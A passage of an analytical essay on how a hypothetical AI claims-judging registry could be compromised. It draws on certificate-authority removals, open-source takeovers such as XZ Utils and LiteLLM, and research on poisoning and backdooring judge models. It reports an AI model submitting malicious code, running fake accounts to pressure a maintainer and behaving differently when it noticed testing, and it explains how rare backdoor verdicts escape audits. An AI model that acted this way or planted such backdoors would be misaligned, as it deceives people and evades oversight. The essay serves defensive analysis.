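| | 12 November 2024 | Chrome begins to block certificates issued after 11 November |
| | Mid-December 2025 | The last of the older certificates expire, given the 13-month limit on their validity |

Removing Symantec took 21 months from the first public complaint. Throughout that time, Chrome kept accepting some Symantec certificates, although Chrome's developers no longer trusted the company to issue them. They did this because rejecting all the certificates at once would have shown security warnings to visitors of every affected website and taught many of them to click past the warnings.

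Removing Entrust was less disruptive, since existing certificates kept working until they expired. Certificate Transparency made this safer, because Chrome uses the timestamps from its logs instead of the issue date in the certificate, which the authority writes and could backdate. Cloudflare reports that Entrust also arranged to supply its customers with certificates from another authority, SSL.com.

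Google used both speeds with eMudhra. The researcher had proved possession of all eight private keys by signing the same short message with each. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) dates the report to 18:05 UTC on 17 October, and Chrome and Firefox blocked the keys the same day. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. Programs that don't check for revocation needed a software update, and some of those updates took longer.

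Google had no such proof against the rest of eMudhra's keys, only doubts about how the company had made them. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* says that eMudhra had not convincingly answered questions about this. Chrome therefore used the Entrust method for the company's remaining root and rejected only certificates first logged after 16 November.

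### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon program. No attack was involved. Falcon runs in the innermost part of Windows so that it can catch malicious software early, and CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. This file caused Falcon to read a 21st input value when the program had supplied only 20, which crashed both Falcon and Windows.

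CrowdStrike had a tool for checking update files before release, but a bug in the tool meant it failed to detect the faulty file. The company also sent the update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first. The update used a channel that customers had already agreed to trust, and someone who takes over a software project can use the same kind of channel.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had disabled about 8.5 million machines by then, less than 1% of all Windows computers. But they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks, and Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. Recovery was slow because the affected computers couldn't start normally to download a correction. Staff often had to go to each machine, start it in a special mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of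 the affected systems were running again by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July.

A crash would be the easier kind of failure for the invented registry. Its model decides a million claims a year, or about 150 in 78 minutes, and those claims would wait if the model crashed. If an update instead made the model slightly too likely to judge flood photographs fake, the registry would keep issuing verdicts, and nobody would have an obvious reason to withdraw the update.

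### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so computers can check that nobody has altered the answer. The chain of signatures ends in a single root key, which makes that key a trust anchor for the whole system. The nonprofit ICANN manages the key and has deliberately made it hard for any one person to use.

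The private key exists only inside tamper-resistant devices and their backups, at two sites in California and Virginia. About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony at one of the sites to sign the working keys for the next three months or so. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, who each hold the key to a box containing a smart card. At least three of them must attend, because the device needs three cards to work. Different members of ICANN's staff control the room and the safes. They follow a published script, and anyone can watch the video. Seven other volunteers hold cards for recovering the backup, and recovery would require five of them.

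These precautions have caused only minor problems so far. In February 2020 a safe wouldn't open, which delayed the ceremony by several days. No user noticed, because the working keys for that period had been signed months earlier.

Replacing the key takes much longer. ICANN planned the first replacement for October 2017 but postponed it by a year after finding that many servers that check signatures might not have the new key yet.

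A registry could borrow this arrangement by requiring three of seven independent people to approve any change to its model's weights or system prompt, so that one bribed engineer could not make the change alone. But a key ceremony is simple to check, because the volunteers can confirm that the device signed the right keys and nothing else. People who approve a new model can confirm that it is the file they agreed on, but they won't know how it will rule on next month's claims. The ceremony also doesn't protect against a fault shared by everything the key signs.

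### Four tests for a model

The first test is whether relying parties can see every verdict. The registry could publish its verdicts in an append-only log, much as developers could log their model releases. This would show whether someone had issued a secret verdict or altered an old one. Website certificates are public anyway, but a flood claim contains a family's address and finances. To protect privacy, the registry could publish cryptographic fingerprints instead of the verdicts themselves. The family could then confirm that its own verdict was in the log, but outsiders could not compare similar claims for patterns.

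A log also depends on people with a reason to read it. A family whose claim is rejected knows about the verdict and has reason to complain. But if the model accepts a forged deed, the person harmed is the land's true owner, who may not know that anyone made a claim. The registry would have to notify the owner, just as Google needs an alert when someone obtains a certificate in its name.

The registry would also need a way to recognize wrong verdicts. DigiNotar's own test found false certificates by comparing them with records from a different office, and Chrome found one with a list that DigiNotar didn't control. The registry would need a similar independent source, such as land records or site inspections that the model neither writes nor interprets. Asking the same model again would add very little evidence that a verdict is correct.

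The registry's relying parties could not lawfully withdraw their trust in the model the way Mozilla withdrew its trust in DigiNotar. A reader commenting on Mozilla's announcement objected that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner while innocent customers suffered. Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that DigiNotar had no right to a place in its products, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. Neither argument works for the registry, because the law gives the model its place and a bank that stopped acting on its verdicts would be breaking the law. Someone would need the power to suspend the model quickly, and whoever held that power would become an attractive target for capture.

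Suspension would also leave earlier verdicts in force. Certificates expire, and the maximum lifetime agreed on by the industry fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 by March 2029, according to Unmitigated Risk, a blog on internet security. But a recorded deed has no expiry date, and banks may already have lent money against it. Fifty days passed between DigiNotar's first false certificate and the revocation of the one used in Iran. In that time the registry would decide about 137,000 claims, and it might have to reopen all of them.

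The last test is whether a replacement is ready. Symantec's customers could buy certificates from many competitors that met the same standard, whereas the Dutch government had to fall back on paper. If the registry kept a second model in reserve, it would not be interchangeable with the first in the way that two certificate authorities are. The agreement rates that Wen and colleagues measured on disputed Polymarket contracts imply that their highest- and lowest-scoring models disagreed with each other on at least 18% of the contracts. Changing models would therefore change who wins some cases, and people who had lost under the old model would reasonably ask for another hearing. Human officials could take over only if the registry still employed enough of them and they had kept in practice.

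### Where the analogy breaks

A false certificate can be shown to be false because the domain's owner, such as Google, knows whether it asked for the certificate. Investigators could therefore list 531 false certificates, though the list was incomplete, and no one at DigiNotar could defend them as reasonable judgments about who owned the domains.

Some of the registry's errors would be like this, such as accepting a deed the seller never signed, but others would be judgment calls. Two experienced officials may disagree about whether a bid met a vaguely worded condition, or whether a crack in a wall predates the flood. If the model rejects the claim, the model's defenders can say the case was close, and they may be right. Even a deliberately planted bias could go unnoticed in such cases, because each verdict would be defensible by itself.

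The closest precedent is probably Entrust, where the evidence was a pattern of incidents rather than a single indisputable failure. Google needed six years of incident reports to conclude that the pattern justified removing Entrust, and the company still described its latest errors as a misunderstanding. Those reports at least compared Entrust's conduct with written technical rules. To build a similar case against the model, critics would first have to agree on how it should have ruled on many disputed claims.

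## How have open-source projects been taken over, and could a model's be?

An organization that wants browsers to accept its root certificate has to submit to audits. Most maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can read and copy, face no such check, and many are volunteers. The hypothetical registry would depend on open-source software to run its model. If the model is open-weight, the registry would also download it from a public site, much as a programmer downloads a free library.

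Attackers have taken control of software projects by earning a maintainer's trust, stealing a maintainer's credentials, or getting an owner to sell the project or give it away. On model-sharing sites, they can also register a name that its owner has given up. Earning trust is the slowest method, and investigators have reconstructed one case almost week by week.

### XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024

XZ Utils is a set of free tools for compressing files. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) explains that package installers and the Linux kernel use it, so a great many servers have a copy. Lasse Collin helped design its file format between 2005 and 2008 and was still maintaining the project in 2021, unpaid and more or less alone.

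On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small patch, or proposed change, to the project's mailing list. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes it as innocuous, and the patches that followed look fine even in hindsight.

The pressure began in April 2022, when a person calling himself Jigar Kumar complained on the list that Collin was too slow to accept Tan's patches, although Collin had already accepted four. In May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologized for the delays, said his resources were too limited and mentioned that Tan might take a bigger role. In June, Kumar wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied the next day that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and pointed out that this was "an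 unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By 29 June, Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. According to the timeline, many of the email addresses involved have never appeared anywhere else, even in leaked data. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) counted eight new participants on the mailing list during this phase, six of whom were active only then, but found no direct link between those accounts and Tan.

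Over the next year and a half, Tan took over one chore after another:

- In November 2022, the project's bug reports began to go to Tan as well as Collin.
- By the end of December 2022, Tan could change the project's code directly.
- In March 2023, Tan published version 5.4.2. Collin had built his last release before the attack in January. (Przymus and Durieux date Tan's first release to December 2022.)
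- Also in March, Tan became the contact for OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that searches important open-source software for bugs.
- In January 2024, Tan moved the project's website to a host that Tan controlled.

Tan's standing in XZ Utils also mattered outside the project. In July 2023, Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to switch off one feature when testing XZ Utils. Lins and colleagues report that an automatic program labeled the request "ready to merge" because Tan was a listed contact with a record of contributions, and that approval followed quickly. The change later made the backdoor harder to detect.

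Tan added the backdoor in February 2024 and released it in version 5.6.0 on the 24th. It would have let the holder of a particular private key run commands on affected servers without logging in. Part of it existed only in the release package, which Tan had assembled by hand, so someone who read the whole public repository would have missed that part. Tan and some newly created accounts then urged Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu, which assemble complete Linux systems for others to install, to adopt the new version.

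In early March, people testing on Red Hat's systems began to see errors caused by the backdoor. Tan, the maintainer responsible for fixing them, published a decoy fix along with a real one and released version 5.6.1 on 9 March.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in XZ Utils by accident. He was investigating why logins on a machine used too much processor time, which he thought was an ordinary performance problem. He told Debian privately on 28 March and published a warning the next day. By then the backdoor was in test versions of Debian and Fedora but hadn't reached their main releases. As far as Przymus and Durieux know, nobody used it.

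### Only eight malicious commits

Collin then had to go through almost three years of Tan's work. Investigators confirmed that eight commits, or recorded changes, were malicious. Przymus and Durieux, whose dataset has 1,020 commits, found that Tan worked mostly on documentation and translations and also reviewed other people's code competently. Anyone who checked this work in 2022 or 2023 would have found a hardworking volunteer.

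Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, looked for a pattern that might have exposed Tan. Ten months after first contributing code, Tan began merging changes that nobody else had reviewed. Nealon searched XZ Utils and 19 related projects for other relative newcomers who had done this. From 1,996 people who had proposed changes, the search picked out Tan and three others, who appear to be legitimate. One of the three had become a project's main maintainer after meeting the previous one in person, and had begun merging unreviewed work after only two months. That contributor did it 43 times, compared with Tan's 24, so the honest contributor looked more suspicious by this measure. Nealon also set the cutoffs after seeing the first results, and the search might well do worse against an attacker whom nobody has caught yet.

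Lins and colleagues propose that projects require a second person's approval for every change, verify the identity of anyone they promote to maintainer, and get proper funding. They admit that attackers can steal identities, and that some developers of privacy tools have good reasons to stay anonymous. A second approver is also hard to find in a project with one tired maintainer. For these reasons, I find funding the most convincing of the three.

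 Paid maintainers have time to review each other's work, and, as Lins and colleagues point out, they cost more to bribe.

### Stolen credentials: keyv and LiteLLM

Tan spent more than two years earning a maintainer's access, but an attacker can get the same access in minutes by stealing a maintainer's account. On 4 August 2026, someone took control of Jared Wray's account on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. Wray maintains keyv, a JavaScript library for storing data. According to Cycode, a security company, the attacker made the first malicious change at 09:02 UTC and released a poisoned version at 09:35. Cycode says nobody has confirmed how the attacker got into the account.

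The poisoned version stole credentials from the machines that installed it and used them to break into more projects. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports that the worm spread to more than 430 packages. CSA Singapore (2026), in *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)*, counts over 1,300 compromised versions of these packages. The two billion installs are the packages' normal monthly traffic, much of it automatic, and are a poor measure of how many people the attack harmed. The poisoned releases had valid provenance because the project's own build system had produced them.

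LiteLLM is closer to the registry's situation. It is a gateway, a program that passes requests to any of more than 100 language models and returns the answers. Its developers published an unusually frank account of how they lost control of it in October 2026, Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*:

1. On 27 May, someone at the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Colleagues noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
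2. On 10 October, an attacker used it to get into the tool and found a token, a stored login credential, that belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub account. With the owner's powers, the attacker then stole the tokens of two engineers.
3. The attacker tried to get a change to the release system approved in the normal way and failed, because few people could approve one. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the protection off.
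4. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

The company's usual release rule should have prevented step 4. It required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to publish more often, so any two engineers could approve a release. Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

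If three of seven independent people had to approve each change to the registry's model, one thief with three stolen credentials could still supply all the approvals. ICANN's ceremony avoids this by having the volunteers turn up in person. A registry that copied ICANN's three-of-seven threshold but let people approve from their laptops would lose most of the protection. The registry would also need to stop an administrator from suspending the rule during a busy week.

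The malicious version of LiteLLM was available for about two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that it was downloaded about 49,000 times and that the attacker was trying out stolen cloud credentials within hours. No affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. This was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. In March, attackers published two malicious versions, which were live for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM traced that attack to another compromised tool, Trivy. The company then tightened its security, but the October attacker got in a different way.

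### Projects that changed hands: event-stream and polyfill.io

Sometimes an owner hands over control. In 2018, Dominic Tarr gave event-stream, a JavaScript library with well over a million downloads a week, to a stranger who had emailed him offering to maintain it. Tarr earned nothing from the library and had stopped using it years earlier. The new maintainer added a component that later turned out to contain code for stealing bitcoin from users of the wallet app Copay. About six weeks later, a developer puzzled by a warning message worked out what the code was for.

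Polyfill.io was a free service that supplied code to help websites work in older browsers. Websites loaded the code from polyfill.io whenever someone visited, so the domain's owner could change what ran on all of them at once. In February 2024, a company called Funnull bought the domain and the project's GitHub account. Andrew Betts, who had created the service but never owned the domain, publicly urged websites to remove the code immediately.

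Four months later, the security company Sansec reported that the service was sending malicious code to some visitors and that more than 100,000 websites were still using it. The code redirected some phone users to a betting site. Funnull hadn't needed to break into anything because it lawfully owned the service. The sale was public and the warning was correct, but many website owners missed the warning or didn't act on it.

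### Abandoned names on model sites

Hugging Face is the main public site for sharing open-weight models. It identifies each model by an account name followed by a model name, and programs use this combined name to download the files. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) that if an account's owner deleted it, someone else could register the same account name and publish different files under the old model's name. Programs that still used that name would then download the new files.

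The researchers tried this with abandoned names that still appeared in the model catalogs of Google and Microsoft, where customers can start a model with a few clicks. Both catalogs supplied the researchers' files, and the researchers gained access to the environment where the model ran. Google has since begun scanning its catalog daily for abandoned models. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names that attackers could exploit in the same way.

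This was a demonstration by researchers who told the companies about it, so it shows that the route worked but not how often criminals have used it. The route is also easier to block than the others, because a registry could detect the switch by keeping its own copy of the model or checking each download against a known fingerprint. Neither measure would have helped against Tan, whose releases were the official ones.

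### A model that pressured a maintainer

Until 2026, people had run every known campaign of this kind. That July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. During the test, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no harm resulted.

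The institute later replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person uninvolved in the test didn't make it attack less often, even though the same model, when asked separately, often answered that such an attack would be harmful. In an October assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that don't look like tests.

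Kumar and Ens were fake accounts used to pressure a maintainer. Somebody had to write their emails and keep up Tan's helpful work for years, which probably limited how many projects one group could target. Przymus and Durieux warned in 2025 that language models could produce believable contributions with little effort. They suggested crediting automated contributions to the tool instead of the person, so that nobody builds a reputation on work a program did. This relies on contributors admitting that they used a program, which an attacker wouldn't do.

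### Who holds these powers in a model project?

The method used to take over XZ wouldn't work directly on most models. Collin accepted improvements from strangers, but a company that trains an open-weight model normally does so privately and doesn't accept outside changes to the weights. Someone in Tan's position would have to get hired or become useful in one of the several parts of the project that do accept outside help.

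**Training data.** Developers train models on public datasets that other people maintain. Some of these are only lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the maintainers have checked it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) calculates that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. The researchers didn't poison anything. The registry's developer would probably also train the model on past rulings, and whoever selects and labels those would have a more direct influence than the owner of a few expired domains.

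Anyone with the right credentials can upload new model weights under a developer's name. In December 2023, the security company Lasso reported that it had found more than 1,500 valid Hugging Face tokens exposed in public code. Some allowed changes to the accounts behind well-known models, including Meta's Llama 2, though Lasso's researchers did not replace any weights. Volunteers also publish compressed copies of popular models that run on cheaper machines. A registry short of money might use one, and would then be trusting the volunteer's account as well as the developer's.

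**The serving software** has the strongest precedents. Besides the two attacks on its own software, LiteLLM describes an attack in May 2026 that put malicious code into the Python package of Mistral, a French model developer. The attackers in these cases wanted credentials, but someone who controlled the registry's gateway could change verdicts without touching the model, because every claim and verdict passes through the gateway.

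| Power | Who usually holds it | Public precedent involving AI | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving training data | The developer's staff; maintainers of public datasets | Carlini and colleagues showed that control of a small share was for sale | A trusted contributor adds slanted rulings to a judging model's data |
| Releasing weights | Anyone who can upload to the developer's account | Lasso found exposed credentials for well-known models | A thief replaces the weights that a public body uses |
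| Owning the repository name | The account holder and the hosting site | Unit 42 took over abandoned names in two companies' catalogs | A criminal does this to a public verification system |
| Maintaining the serving software | Companies and volunteers | Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM and of Mistral's package | An attacker uses such access to change verdicts |
| Selling or giving away the project | The developer's owners; a volunteer who wants to stop | The precedents here, event-stream and polyfill.io, are ordinary software | A buyer changes a model that others already rely on |

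Everything in the last column is inference. The evidence is also weaker for the upper rows than for the serving software, because researchers only demonstrated the weakness in the upper rows, while attackers exploited the one in LiteLLM.

A compromised model would also be harder to clean up than XZ Utils. Debian could go back to an older version of XZ Utils within a day, and Collin could read Tan's commits one by one and remove the bad ones. A registry could also go back to older weights, but those might be affected too if the suspect had been selecting training data for three years. Nobody can identify that person's contribution by reading the weights, so the developer would have to remove the data they selected and train the model again.

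### Do open projects catch attacks?

Defenders of open source can point out that all of these attacks came to light, usually because of outsiders. Freund, who didn't work on XZ Utils, could trace the fault because he had access to the code. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that a researcher at another company, Upwind, raised the alarm about LiteLLM 26 minutes after the malicious release. LiteLLM's own staff became aware of it most of an hour later. In the keyv case, OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, appeared less than two hours after the poisoned version. A closed product would have given outsiders less to examine, and a company's employees can betray it as easily as a project's volunteers can.

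This argument has an obvious selection effect, since the list leaves out attacks that nobody caught. The keyv and LiteLLM attacks were also conspicuous, because they stole passwords from thousands of machines and security companies watch new packages for that kind of behavior. XZ Utils is a better guide to a quiet attack, and its backdoor was caught by luck. The backdoor had been out for 33 days when Freund reported it. Distributions had accepted it, and testers had seen its side effects without recognizing them. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 summit of US government agencies where one participant said that no one is really reviewing open-source code. That's too sweeping, but it fits what happened to XZ Utils before Freund found the backdoor.

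In 33 days the invented registry would decide about 90,000 claims. It also couldn't rely on the kind of clue that led Freund to the XZ backdoor, whose extra code used extra processor time. A model with altered weights does the same amount of arithmetic as before and takes just as long, so its verdicts might be the only sign of tampering.

Participants at the summit pointed out that buyers of commercial software know who the vendor is but can't see how the product was developed, while buyers of open-source software can follow the development but often don't know who the developers are. A registry that uses an open-weight model from a well-known company may have the same problem as the commercial buyer, because the published weights don't record how the company produced them. Hamer and colleagues report that participants worried about poisoned public models, even ones with millions of downloads,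 and wanted a list of what had gone into each.

One participant described a simpler precaution, waiting between a day and several weeks before installing an update. A week's delay would have protected a registry from the malicious versions of keyv and LiteLLM. It wouldn't have been long enough for event-stream or XZ Utils, and it wouldn't have helped a website that loaded its code live from polyfill.io. Urgent security fixes would also arrive a week late, unless somebody had the power to make exceptions, as LiteLLM did in October.

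Waiting to install an update helps only if other people install it first and notice that something is wrong. Thousands of companies run LiteLLM, but a model trained to judge one country's deeds and flood claims may have only one user. If that user is the registry, nobody else would be testing the new version while it waited.

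## Can a judging model carry a backdoor that ordinary tests miss?

A backdoor in the registry's model would need to do much less than the one in XZ Utils. It would only have to change a "reject" to an "accept" when a claim contained the trigger, and "accept" is one of the model's two normal answers.

The attacker can also easily deliver the trigger, because claimants write their own claims. Someone might also find wording that misleads a model that has no backdoor, but that is a separate weakness, and fixing it would not remove a backdoor.

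### Twenty corrupt verdicts in a million

Suppose an attacker gets a backdoor into the registry's model, perhaps through a stolen release account, and uses it on 20 claims in a year. If those claims are bids for large public contracts, the attacker may never need more.

The registry decides a million claims a year, so 20 corrupt verdicts lower its accuracy by 20 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.002 percentage points. A model that was right 90% of the time would be right 89.998% of the time. No realistic accuracy test could detect so small a drop. If officials checked 10,000 random verdicts, chance alone would typically move their estimate by √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points, 150 times the drop. A test before deployment would be even less likely to detect the backdoor, because the test claims would almost certainly not contain the trigger.

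Officials could still come across one of the corrupt verdicts themselves. If they audit a random 1% of claims, each corrupt verdict has a 99% chance of escaping. The chance that all 20 escape is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the audit includes at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Larger audits do better but soon require a large staff:

| Share of claims audited | Claims checked per year | Chance of including at least one of the 20 |
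|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 18% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 64% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 88% |
| 14% | 140,000 | 95% |

These figures assume that the official always recognizes a corrupt verdict. If officials recognize only half of them, the 1% audit succeeds about 10% of the time. Officials would also have to tell fraud from ordinary error. With an error rate like the one Chainlink measured, an audit of 10,000 claims would turn up about 1,070 honest mistakes and, on average, 0.2 corrupt verdicts, so an official who did find a corrupt verdict would probably record it as another honest mistake.

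Choosing claims by value would work much better than choosing them at random. If officials checked the 10,000 most valuable claims each year, and the attacker was after large contracts, the audit would include all 20 of the attacker's claims. The attacker could stay below the cutoff, but that would limit the damage.

### BadJudge

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well backdoors work in judging models, which grade the answers of other models. AI developers often use these judges in place of human graders. The researchers trained a version of Mistral 7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, to score answers from 1 to 5. They poisoned part of its training data so that it would favor answers containing a trigger, and used a second model as a contestant whose answers always contained the trigger.

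The contestant's answers to 80 standard questions were poor. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that served as a reference, gave them about 1.6 on average, and the judge gave them roughly the same before the poisoning. The judge's scores afterward depended on how much of the training data the attacker controlled. These are the results for the most conspicuous of three triggers, with 10% of the data poisoned:

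| What the attacker controlled | Average score before | Average score after | Share of answers with the top score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text of some training examples | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1% |
| The text and the grades | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25% |
| The text, the grades and the choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 94% |

One of the other triggers did much better when the attacker controlled only the text and the grades, raising the average score from 2.38 to 4.62.

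The study's best-known result is that poisoning 1% of the training data raised the contestant's score from 1.4 to 4.6. This also requires full control over which examples to poison, which someone who prepares the training set or supplies the finished weights would have. A stranger who posts text online and hopes that a developer will collect it has less control. In that case, the two less conspicuous triggers were ineffective, and the contestant's average score fell slightly.

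Tong and colleagues also measured whether the poisoned judge still behaved normally on clean answers, with mixed results. The original judge gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o-mini only 42.5% of the time, so there was little accuracy to preserve. After poisoning, agreement rose by as much as 12.5 percentage points in some versions and fell by as much as 22.5 in others. With only 80 questions, differences of a few points mean little. Another version, which picked the better of two answers, preferred the attacker's answer 95% of the time, but its accuracy on clean pairs dropped from 79% to 54%. A registry that compared a new model with the old one on a few hundred past claims would notice a drop that large.

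Researchers put a backdoor in a toxicity filter, a small model that decides whether a message is safe to pass on to a larger one. They poisoned 10% of the training data of a filter with about one billion parameters, and the share of toxic messages it wrongly passed in the attack test rose from 45% to 83% (the paper's abstract gives 89%). Its accuracy on ordinary messages barely changed, going from 92.72% to 92.74%, so anyone who checked only that accuracy would have had no reason to reject the poisoned filter.

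Tong and colleagues also attacked a small model that ranks documents by how well they answer a search query. The attacked model ranked the poisoned document first for 96.9% of 6,980 queries. The registry might use such a model to choose which land records the adjudicator sees. A backdoor in the ranking model could then determine the outcome of a case even if the adjudicator had no backdoor.

The researchers also found that model merging, which takes little compute, can defend against the backdoor. Merging averages the corresponding weights of two models trained from the same starting point. In the strongest attack, it reduced the share of top scores from 94% to zero and the average score from 4.9 to 1.6, even though both models had been through poisoned training. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose from 45% to 54%. Further training on clean data reduced the share of top scores to 6%, but it requires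 data that the registry knows to be clean.

Merging did not lower the inflated scores from the weakest attack, which averaged 2.33 before merging and 2.38 after, while agreement fell from 55% to 35%. An attacker who expects the registry to merge its models may also find a backdoor that survives averaging. I still think merging is a sensible precaution for a registry that trains its own judge, provided it then tests the merged model from scratch, since averaging will also change some honest verdicts.

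### How much poison does it take?

An attacker without access to the judge's own training set might try to poison the public text that developers use to pretrain large models. Researchers used to assume that this would require control of a fixed percentage of the text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

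Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. At every size, 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor, while 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

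That backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which anyone at the registry would notice. In a second set of experiments, closer to a corrupt verdict, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo further to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. The researchers didn't test whether a few hundred documents could teach a model to accept forged deeds, or whether 250 would still be enough for the much larger models now in use.

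A backdoor planted early in training may also fade. In a test on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that had worked almost every time. This fading gives some protection against poisoned web pages, because the developer trains the model on a lot of other material afterward. It protects less against someone who can add to the registry's past rulings, because the model would probably learn from those last.

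Checking those rulings for poison looks easier than checking verdicts. Suppose 250 of the 100,000 rulings in the training set are poisoned. A random check of 1% of the rulings would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^250) of including at least one poisoned ruling, compared with 18% for the audit of verdicts. The reviewer would still have to recognize a false ruling written to look ordinary.

Testing a suspicious batch by training a trial model on it may not work either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data can look harmless alone but become effective once someone adds clean data. They trained the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when a trigger was present, but it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time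 with the trigger present and never without it. With the trigger present, a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model answered in German 98.7% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that without the clean examples for contrast, the model can't learn that the unusual behavior goes with the trigger rather than the task itself. The effect was smaller for harmful behavior, where misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% in the eight-billion-parameter model. Clean data on unrelated subjects didn't produce the effect.

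This result is consistent with the finding that clean training weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues added clean text after the model had learned the backdoor, whereas Clarke and colleagues mixed closely matching clean examples into the same training. The result also means that a registry can't clear a contractor's batch of rulings by testing that batch alone, because the registry's own honest rulings could be the clean data that makes the poison work. The registry would have to test the final model, which would require a way to find a trigger it doesn't know.

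### What the undetectability theorem proves

Cryptographers have shown that in some cases nobody can find such a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can test the model's accuracy on past applications, but it can't easily check whether the company has kept a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few digits. The company could then sell that method to applicants.

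Their definition compares two training procedures. The honest one returns a classifier *h*, which answers either +1 or −1, for "approve" or "refuse". The dishonest one returns a classifier *h̃* and a secret key. For any input *x*, someone with the key can quickly compute a slightly different input *x′* such that *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test *T* can tell the two classifiers apart, meaning that for every such test the difference

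|Pr[*T*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*T*(*h̃*) = 1]|

is negligibly small. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

The paper proves that a backdoor can escape two kinds of tester. The first kind can submit inputs and see the answers but can't look inside the model. Against this tester, a dishonest trainer can put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. Someone without the trainer's secret key can't find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers disagree, for much the same reason that an outsider can't forge a certificate authority's signature. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help that person make new ones. So if the registry doesn't trust whoever trained a model, no number of test claims can prove that the model has no backdoor.

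The other tester is much stronger because it has the complete weights and the training data. The proof for this case covers only two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and one with a single hidden layer of random weights. It also depends on stronger assumptions, namely that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and about hidden patterns in random data have no efficient solution.

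Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", but their proofs do not cover the language models that a registry might use. Those models have many layers, and their weights come from long training instead of a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) identifies both as limits of the 2022 result. It also describes a later extension to arbitrary networks and language models, which relies on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

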